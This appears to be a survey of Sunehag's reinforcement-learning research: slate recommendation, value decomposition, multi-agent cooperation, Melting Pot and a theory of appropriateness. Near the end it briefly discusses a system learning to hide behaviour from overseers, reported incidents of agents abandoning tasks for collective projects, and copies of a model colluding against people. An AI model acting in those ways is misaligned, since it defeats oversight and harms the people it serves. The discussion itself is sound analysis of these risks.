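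Recommendation systems usually show several items together, called a *slate*. There are about 10^41 possible ordered slates of 10 items drawn from 13,138. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Attention for Slate Markov Decision Processes*, Sunehag, Evans and colleagues (2015) describe an agent that fills a slate one slot at a time. For each slot, it tries each candidate item, temporarily filling the remaining slots with copies of that item, and keeps the item that gives the whole slate the highest value.

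This step-by-step choice achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best slate's value if adding an item never lowers the value and raises it by less as the list grows. Sunehag and colleagues proved that the value has both properties if users look at the items in order and a session ends with no reward once a user ignores the whole slate. Their test environments met neither condition, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the results, although the researchers trained the agents on a version where ignoring the slate ended the session.

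They compared the method with an agent that rates items individually and shows the highest-rated ones. In tests with 835, 1,597 and 13,138 items and slates of up to 10, the agent that valued whole slates did much better overall. The simpler agent tended to add popular but less valuable items, which drew users away from its best recommendation. In the largest environment, however, the better agent only matched the best short-sighted policy. When they raised rewards to a power greater than 1 during training, large rewards counted for more and the agent found far better long-term strategies. This resembles the optimism in Sunehag's theory because it makes an agent more willing to pursue large but uncertain rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) later extended the approach with explicit models of how users choose, including the option of choosing nothing.

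### Team values into individual values

A team of agents also has too many joint actions. If each agent has eight actions, two agents have 64 combinations and ten have more than a billion. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) studies teams in which every agent receives the same reward and sees only its own surroundings.

The two obvious ways to train such a team both have problems. Agents that each learn independently from the team reward can't tell how much of it they earned, especially when they can't see what their teammates did. If a central controller learns about joint actions instead, the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. A central controller may also produce a *lazy agent*. Suppose one player in a two-player football team has become a good scorer. When the weaker player shoots, the team usually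 does worse, so the weaker player learns to stop trying and never improves.

A value-decomposition network (VDN) approximates the team's Q-function by a sum with one term per agent:

Q(h₁, …, h_d, a₁, …, a_d) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Q_d(h_d, a_d),

where hᵢ is what agent i has observed and done, and aᵢ is its next action. In training, the program adds up the individual values, compares the total with the team reward plus the predicted future value, and adjusts all the individual networks to reduce the error. No agent needs a reward of its own. If one agent is about to deliver an item, its own observations help its network predict the coming reward. Its teammate's network may see nothing unusual and can learn only an average, so most of the credit goes to the agent whose observations explain the reward.

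After training, each agent can choose its action alone. Suppose the first agent's two actions have values 3 and 1, and the second's have values 2 and 5. The highest possible sum is 3 + 5, which the agents reach by each picking their higher-valued action. This works because neither agent's values depend on what the other does. Ten agents with eight actions each need only 80 values in total.

Summing the agents' values fits naturally when the team reward is itself a sum of parts that each depend on one agent's observations and actions. Even then, the sum is an approximation, because one agent's future rewards may depend on whether another gets in its way. The individual values also don't reliably show how much each agent contributed, since adding 10 to all of one agent's values and subtracting 10 from all of another's changes neither the total nor any agent's choices. Sunehag and colleagues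 therefore did not require each agent's value to match a particular individual reward.

They tested the method on three kinds of two-player game in small grid worlds, where each agent could see only four squares ahead and two to either side:

- In Switch, the agents start at opposite ends of a map and have to swap sides, sometimes through a corridor only one can use at a time. The team scores 1 whenever an agent reaches its goal.
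- In Fetch, the agents collect items and bring them back, scoring 3 for a pick-up and 5 for a delivery. The best strategy is to take turns.
- In Checkers, one agent earns the team 10 for an apple and loses 10 for a lemon, while for the other agent the amounts are 1 and −1. The less sensitive agent should clear away the lemons and leave the apples to its teammate.

The seven tasks included three maps each for Switch and Fetch. The baselines were independent learners and a central controller that chose joint actions. Sunehag and colleagues ran each design ten times on each task, for 50,000 episodes. Separate agents with value decomposition did much better than either baseline, with or without further improvements. A central controller that used the sum of the agents' values scored between those agents and the baselines. The paper compares final scores as fractions of the best design's score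 on each task, so the ranking is clear but absolute performance is less so.

The lazy agent problem recurred in the one-corridor version of Fetch when each agent had its own network weights. The agents solved the task when they shared weights and each was told its role. In Checkers, sharing weights caused problems because one agent's rewards were ten times as large as the other's, but letting the agents exchange information helped. The individual values in Fetch were also meaningful, since each agent's value generally rose before its own pick-ups and deliveries, even though the team reward never identified which agent was responsible.

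All these experiments involved only two agents, and even with two agents, a sum of individual values cannot represent some team rewards. Suppose each agent can choose A or B, and the team gets 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. In any sum of individual values, the total for AA and BB equals the total for AB and BA, but the true totals are 2 and 0. If all four combinations count equally, the best additive fit gives each of them 0.5, so the agents cannot use it to choose between actions.

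The result is different if the agents already favour A. If each chooses A 90 per cent of the time, the fit gives AA about 0.98 and AB about 0.18, so both agents keep choosing A. The estimate for BB is −0.62, although its true value is 1. Whether the team coordinates can therefore depend on which combinations it tries.

*QMIX* (2018) replaced the sum with another network that combines the individual values. The only restriction is that the team's value must never fall when an individual value rises, so each agent can still find its part of the best joint action alone. The combination can also depend on the full state of the world, which is available during training. For example, suppose a team of two gets 1 if both agents press a button and 0 otherwise. The best additive fit gives 0.75 when both press and −0.25 when neither does, but QMIX can represent the payoffs exactly.

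QMIX still cannot represent the matching game. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that under QMIX, each agent's ranking of its own actions stays the same whatever its teammates do. Matching requires an agent to prefer A when its teammate chooses A, and B when its teammate chooses B. The table shows one of the best fits QMIX can achieve when all combinations count equally.

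| Actions | True reward | Best sum (VDN) | A best fit for QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A, B | 0 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| B, A | 0 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| B, B | 1 | 0.5 | 1/3 |

The QMIX values would lead both agents to choose A, a good result even though three of the four values are wrong. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) uses this by giving better joint actions more weight in the fit. Value decomposition has since become textbook material. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents QMIX as an extension of VDN and notes that some problems don't allow such a decomposition.

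### One agent as several rivals

Sunehag later used the same sum to help a single agent explore. In *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)*, Sunehag, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2023) considered environments with several separate ways to earn reward, which they call niches. An ordinary learner tends to find an easy niche and stay there, because small random deviations rarely lead to a better one. In ecology, however, a species that already occupies a niche makes it less attractive to newcomers.

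The DTE agent contains several policies, called *heads*, which share the neural network layers that process observations and store memories. At the start of each episode the agent picks one head to act. That head learns from the real rewards. The other heads learn from the same experience as if every reward had been zero. If head i acted and the return was R, the loss to reduce is

(Qᵢ − R)² + (sum of the other heads' Q-values)².

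Suppose the first of two heads makes 90 per cent of the visits to a niche worth 1. If the second head cannot tell which of them is acting, it learns from a reward of 1 for its own tenth of the visits and zero for the rest. It therefore values the niche at about 0.1 and prefers an unoccupied niche worth 0.75. This method makes familiar options look worse, rather than making unfamiliar ones look attractive as optimism does. The effect can fade as the heads learn to recognise their own behaviour, so several of them can eventually settle in the best niche.

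The method assumes that rewards are never negative, because if they were, a value of zero might make a bad niche look attractive. The new loss can be smaller than the corresponding VDN loss when the acting head overestimates its return, although the paper states that it never is. For example, if the head overestimates by 1 and the other values add up to 1, the new loss is 2 and the VDN loss is 4. The experiments don't depend on the paper's claim.

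In the first experiment, an agent looked for mushrooms in a maze and could eat one per episode. Green mushrooms gave a reward of 0.75 per step, blue ones 1 and the harder-to-find red ones 1.25. Sunehag and colleagues compared DTE with an otherwise identical agent whose nine heads each learned only from their own episodes. All nine of that agent's heads settled on blue. With DTE, two heads settled on green, two on blue and five on red.

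The other experiments used simulated chemistry, in which agents carry molecules around and earn rewards from reactions. In the simpler experiment, the best strategy was to bring two green molecules together. All nine heads of the ordinary agent stayed with red molecules. Two of DTE's heads learned the green strategy early, and the other seven eventually learned it too.

In the hardest task, the agent could earn a little by holding a particular molecule, or much more by keeping two cycles of reactions going and combining their by-products. An ordinary one-headed agent never got beyond the easy reward. DTE learned to run both cycles with either two heads or nine, but one head got five times as many training episodes as each of the others. The extra training helped that head leave the easy niche quickly, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the exclusion rule as clearly as the maze result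 does. The researchers designed all these environments to contain tempting but inferior niches, and the results give little indication of how common such niches are elsewhere.

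## Cooperation and social norms among learning agents

Value decomposition suits a team whose members all receive the same reward. In most of Sunehag's other work on groups, each agent has its own reward, so cooperation has to come from the agents' circumstances or from how they treat one another. A 2023 review of cooperation that Sunehag wrote with Yali Du, Leibo and others makes the same distinction, separating agents with a common goal, which only need to coordinate, from agents that could gain by working together but also have reasons for conflict.

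### Flocks and crowded islands

In *Reinforcement Learning Agents acquire Flocking and Symbiotic Behaviour in Simulated Ecosystems*, Sunehag, Liu and colleagues (2019) asked whether group behaviour could arise just from learning to eat and avoid being eaten. Each ecosystem had prey, mid-level predators and apex predators, all able to see and act only at short range. The agents learned independently, with no reward or special action to encourage coordination. The researchers used a grid world with up to thousands of agents and a three-dimensional physics simulator with tens. In both, they constantly changed which agents shared a habitat.

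The agents learned to coordinate both within and across species. In a food chain, prey and apex predators can benefit from cooperating against a mid-level predator, which eats the prey and is eaten by the apex predator. Flocking also appeared in *Emergent Escape-based Flocking Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), where the agents' only goal was to avoid capture and a flock could distract the predator. Turning away from the predator would have earned them more reward, but the learning algorithms never arrived at that strategy. Cooperation that emerges from training may therefore be suboptimal for the agents, and more training or a better algorithm could undo it.

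In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2018) made population sizes depend on the rewards agents earn, following Thomas Malthus's 1798 argument that populations grow when incomes rise. The agents are divided into species, and members of a species share one neural network. They live on islands, which are copies of the same environment. After each episode, a species shifts its members towards the islands where they earned the most reward, while a term in the update keeps a few on the others. The total number of agents stays fixed, so one island's population can grow only if others shrink.

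A successful island gets crowded, and crowding changes which strategies earn the most reward. In one game, young clams swim until they settle permanently, and then earn reward at every step. The best spots are more than ten steps from the start. An agent training alone never finds them, because settling one step earlier always earns one more step of reward, which pushes it towards settling at once. In a crowd, clams that settle too close together earn nothing, so the agents learn to spread out and some reach the best spots.

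When the researchers later tested these agents alone, they still swam to the good spots. Agents that had trained alone did not do so consistently, even with an extra reward for curiosity. Agents trained in constant crowds of 32 also discovered the spots, but less reliably, and eventually went back to settling at once. Crowding alone was therefore enough for the discovery, while changing population sizes seem to have made it last. (Diversity Through Exclusion later created a similar pressure inside a single agent.)

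In a second game, animals eat two kinds of shrub, each of which suppresses the growth of the other. An animal's reward rises as it keeps eating one kind and drops to 1 when it switches. Eating one kind lets the other grow, so specialists in one help specialists in the other. Four species earned more reward than a single species, both in total and per agent, because a single species had to fit both diets into one network and work out when to use each. This held even when one diet gave a reward of at most 8 per shrub and the other up to 250. But the specialists helped each other only as a by-product of feeding themselves, and they had no way to persuade others to take the worse diet.

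### Paying others to cooperate

In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), Yang, Li and colleagues, including Sunehag, let agents reward one another. Their simplest example is a room with a door that opens only if an agent pulls a lever. With two agents, the one that leaves gets 10 and the one that pulls the lever loses 1, so neither has an incentive to pull it. If the agent that leaves gives the other 2 for pulling the lever, they end up with 8 and 1.

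Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble discovering this, because it looks for the benefits of an action within the same episode. A payment changes the other agent's behaviour only after that agent has learned from it, usually over many episodes. Yang and colleagues therefore gave each agent a separate function that sets its payments, and trained it in a cycle:

1. The agents play an episode and receive rewards from the environment and from each other.
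2. Each agent updates its policy to earn more of this combined reward.
3. They play again with the new policies, and each agent estimates how its payments affected what it earned from the environment.
4. Each agent adjusts its payments to raise those earnings, minus what the payments cost.

The estimate in step 3 uses the chain rule:

dJᵢ/dηᵢ = Σⱼ (dθⱼ/dηᵢ) · (dJᵢ/dθⱼ)

Here ηᵢ denotes the parameters of agent i's incentive function, θⱼ agent j's updated policy, and Jᵢ agent i's expected reward from the environment. The first factor measures how the incentives changed what agent j learned, and the second measures how much that change affected agent i's expected reward.

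Yang and colleagues proved that two such agents converge to mutual cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma if they calculate these effects exactly. This game has the same structure as the fishing example. In the room with the lever, the agents came close to the best possible total of 9. In a version with three agents, where two must pull the lever, they came close to the best possible total of 8. Ordinary learners ended with negative totals, and learners that could give rewards as just another action succeeded only in some runs. In Cleanup, where apples stop growing if the river gets too dirty, one agent cleaned the river while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they did almost as well as agents under a central controller.

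The results are less encouraging when only one agent can offer incentives. In the prisoner's dilemma, such an agent got an ordinary learner to cooperate and then defected itself. Together they scored about −3, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation. Agents cannot refuse incentives in this method, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to stop an agent from using them to exploit others. The basic method also gives each agent full knowledge of how the others learn. A version that estimated the other agents' policies from their behaviour still solved the lever problem, but more slowly. The researchers also set the maximum incentive by hand, high enough to outweigh what an agent loses by cooperating. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) addresses cases where the rewards change.

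### Melting Pot: behaviour among strangers

Agents that train together can become so used to each other that they fail with anyone else. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) describes a test for this, which separates the physical world from the agents in it. A *substrate* is a map with its objects and rules. Researchers can train a *focal population* on a substrate by any method and for as long as they like. They then test these agents in the same substrate with a *background population* of pre-trained bots that the agents have never met. The focal agents cannot learn during the test. A substrate combined with a particular background population is called a *scenario*.

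In some scenarios the focal agents are in the majority, and in others they are visitors who have to adapt to how the bots behave. Other tests fill every place with copies of a single focal agent to see what would happen if everyone behaved as it does.

One substrate, Clean Up, is a version of the river game with berries instead of apples. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each agent sees an area of 11 × 11 squares. Agents earn reward for picking berries but not for cleaning the river. One of the bots for this game cleans only if other players are cleaning. If it joins a group of focal agents that all learned to pick berries and leave the cleaning to others, nobody cleans, so the river fills with dirt and the berries stop growing. If a few of the focal agents clean, the bot helps them and there are more berries for everyone.

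The score is the average reward of the focal agents, rescaled so that the worst agent tested gets 0 and the best gets 1. If the worst averaged 20 and the best 220, a population averaging 120 would score 0.5. The comparison includes an agent that acts at random and an "exploiter" trained directly on the test scenario. Exploiters were meant to show roughly how well an agent could do, but in Clean Up they often did badly because they had learned to be selfish. A score of 1 therefore means only that no other tested agent did better.

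The 2021 version of Melting Pot had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 substrates and more than 250 scenarios, and let players have different roles. Sunehag co-wrote both papers.

In 2021, Leibo and colleagues compared three learning algorithms, training each agent for a billion steps. V-MPO, a general-purpose algorithm, had the highest average score, followed by OPRE, which was designed for groups of agents, and the older A3C. But all three did about equally well in games that mix cooperation and conflict. No algorithm learned the cooking games, where agents scored no better than random even in training.

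They also trained versions of each algorithm on the group's shared reward. These "prosocial" agents did worse overall, partly because of the lazy agent problem familiar from value decomposition, and partly because they had met only cooperators in training and could not defend themselves against anyone else. In a stag hunt, where cooperation is rewarded only if others join in, two of the prosocial versions matched their selfish counterparts in training but scored close to random with unfamiliar agents. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random.

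Melting Pot has an important gap as a safety test. Its main score leaves out the rewards of the background population, so an agent can score well by taking advantage of these strangers. The researchers measured the strangers' rewards separately and found that they generally did better alongside prosocial agents. Agapiou and colleagues suggest using this measure as a sign of how agents might affect people. It is a weak sign, since the strangers are bots trained for particular behaviours in small grid worlds, while people also talk, bargain and change their minds during an encounter. The 2021 suite also left out language, and its focal agents know the physical setting thoroughly before the test. A deployed system lacks that advantage, so a high score is poor evidence of how it would treat its users.

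### How people decide what is appropriate

Visitors in Melting Pot have to pick up the habits of the group they join. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets, Sunehag and 11 colleagues tried to explain how people do this and what it means for AI.

In this theory, people decide mostly by completing patterns, much as a language model continues a text, whereas reinforcement learning assumes that an agent maximises reward. A person in effect answers three questions, taken from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen: What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does a person like me do in a situation like this?

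Suppose that Alice is hungry, likes apples and sees an apple and a banana. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she probably eats the banana. She also eats the banana if she remembers that eating apples is forbidden, but that memory will affect what she does in many other situations too. This is meant as a useful model of people, not necessarily a description of how brains really work.

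A *convention* is a pattern of behaviour that people repeat mainly because others have done it before. The paper defines this with a thought experiment in which every "hello" in someone's memories of greetings is replaced with "duck duck duck". That person would then start greeting people with "duck duck duck". Skills, such as a good way of working wood, are different because people copy them for their results. A convention in which everyone has a part needs each person to be very reliable. If ten people each independently play their part 95 per cent of the time, the whole pattern succeeds only about 60 per cent of the time.

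Conventions become norms through *sanctions*, which in this theory include any expression of approval or disapproval. A behaviour is a norm if people throughout a society conventionally approve of it or disapprove of the alternative. Unlike rewards and punishments in reinforcement learning, sanctions can work without the person who misbehaved noticing them. For example, people who hear gossip about a queue-jumper learn that others disapprove of jumping queues.

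Leibo and colleagues conjecture that a group with established norms will tend to keep them and that newcomers will adopt them. Each sanction discourages the behaviour it punishes and sets a precedent for further sanctions. They also note that norms can change quickly, citing an experiment in which a whole group switched to a minority's convention once the minority reached about 25 per cent of the group.

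Appropriate behaviour depends on the situation, people's roles and their culture. A person may joke about their own father but take offence when a friend agrees too heartily. People can state some norms as rules, such as a speed limit of 65 miles an hour, while others are hard to put into words, such as how close to stand in conversation. The two kinds of norm can conflict, as when everyone on a road expects drivers to do 75 despite the posted limit.

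### Many standards instead of one

The authors contrast this with efforts to align AI with a single set of values. Their main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 idea of "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up closer together. They doubt that people's deepest disagreements would disappear under those conditions. They argue that any morality everyone accepted would be too general to settle real questions, since the moralities people live by are full of local detail. In their view, societies hold together because laws, courts and norms keep disputes under control, and people who lose one dispute still have reasons to stay involved. They also distinguish their approach from pluralistic alignment, which usually combines many people's views to guide one system. They would prefer many systems with different standards.

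In their plan, one company builds a base model with basic safety, ethical and legal safeguards. Communities and app developers then adapt copies of it. They can write explicit rules into the model's instructions and teach it unwritten norms by further training on the approval and disapproval that members already express. The same model could then curse in a comedy-writing app but not in one for kindergarten teachers, and users would show which standard they expect by choosing an app. According to the authors, today's chatbots often fall back on the bland language of a corporate helpline because they know so little about who is listening and why.

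This approach differs from alignment less than it seems to, because a community that chooses norms for its AI still needs the system to follow them, and this is a large part of what alignment researchers work on. The authors consider the problem easier than it once seemed, because a language model can already identify a candy wrapper as more likely to be rubbish than a phone. They expect failures to look like an actor forgetting its part. However, a model may still fail to follow a norm that it can describe correctly.

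They also doubt that everyone can at least agree on preventing AI from killing all humans. They argue that because people dispute how much money and effort this deserves, the goal belongs to a particular subculture's values. But a dispute over priorities doesn't show that the goal itself is in dispute, since people who argue over a fire brigade's budget may all want their houses to remain standing.

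The authors acknowledge that harmful norms are a harder problem for the theory. Slavery was once considered appropriate, and they cite research showing that women take on more than their share of thankless tasks at work. A system that learns from its community will learn such norms too. The safeguards in the base model are meant to set limits, but somebody has to decide what those limits are. An extremist network could instruct its chatbot to deny the Holocaust, and the authors leave open whether the provider should prevent this. They suggest involving the affected groups in writing the policy and expect the question to remain difficult for a long time.

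If people disagree about a system's norms, they can leave for another one, which gives developers a reason to listen. The authors note that this works poorly if leaving means losing touch with friends. They also consider a government that orders every chatbot to rebuke impolite users. They find the idea "relatively dystopian" but recognise that this reaction comes from their own society's norms. The theory explains why people accept some decisions as legitimate, but it doesn't determine which decisions they ought to accept.

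A group of users can also teach a system bad behaviour on purpose, as happened to Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. Leibo and colleagues recommend checking whose feedback is trustworthy, testing systems against coordinated attacks and waiting before using newly learned norms. These precautions would help less against a system that behaves well only while someone is watching. People can sanction only what they see, so a system that learns from sanctions could learn to avoid disapproval by hiding what it does.

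The authors also warned that if people cannot sanction machines that talk mostly to each other, the machines' norms may drift away from human values. The incidents reported in August 2026, in which agents dropped their tasks for collective projects, look like an early case. Shared projects aren't necessarily norms in the paper's sense, which would also require the agents to approve or disapprove of one another's behaviour. The agents hadn't simply misunderstood their instructions, so the case also counts against the authors' optimism about systems that understand what people mean.

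### Simulated societies and agents that predict themselves

Language models can also simulate societies in words. In January 2025, Sunehag and Leibo introduced Simulation Streams, a way to program such simulations as a repeating series of small steps. Each step updates some of the variables that describe the world and its characters. A language model makes some of the updates, while fixed rules keep the simulation consistent over hundreds or thousands of rounds. Their examples include a market economy and three people playing catch in a park, but these aren't evidence about how real groups behave.

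Hutter has returned to the theory of ideal agents without Sunehag, in a team mostly at Google. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI to worlds that contain other agents like it. AIXI treats its own policy as separate from the world it predicts. The new agents also predict their own actions, so their actions become evidence about what similar agents will do. If two identical agents played the fishing game, each could expect the other to make the same choice. It would then compare a payoff of 3 if both hold back with 1 if both overfish, and hold back.

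Meulemans and colleagues proved that such agents settle into behaviour that is nearly the best response to their own beliefs, provided those beliefs allow for the world they are actually in. They also constructed a set of possible worlds that meets this condition and includes every computable one. Like AIXI, these agents are theoretical ideals. The result doesn't guarantee that cooperation among similar agents will benefit anyone else, and copies of one model could work together at the expense of the people around them.
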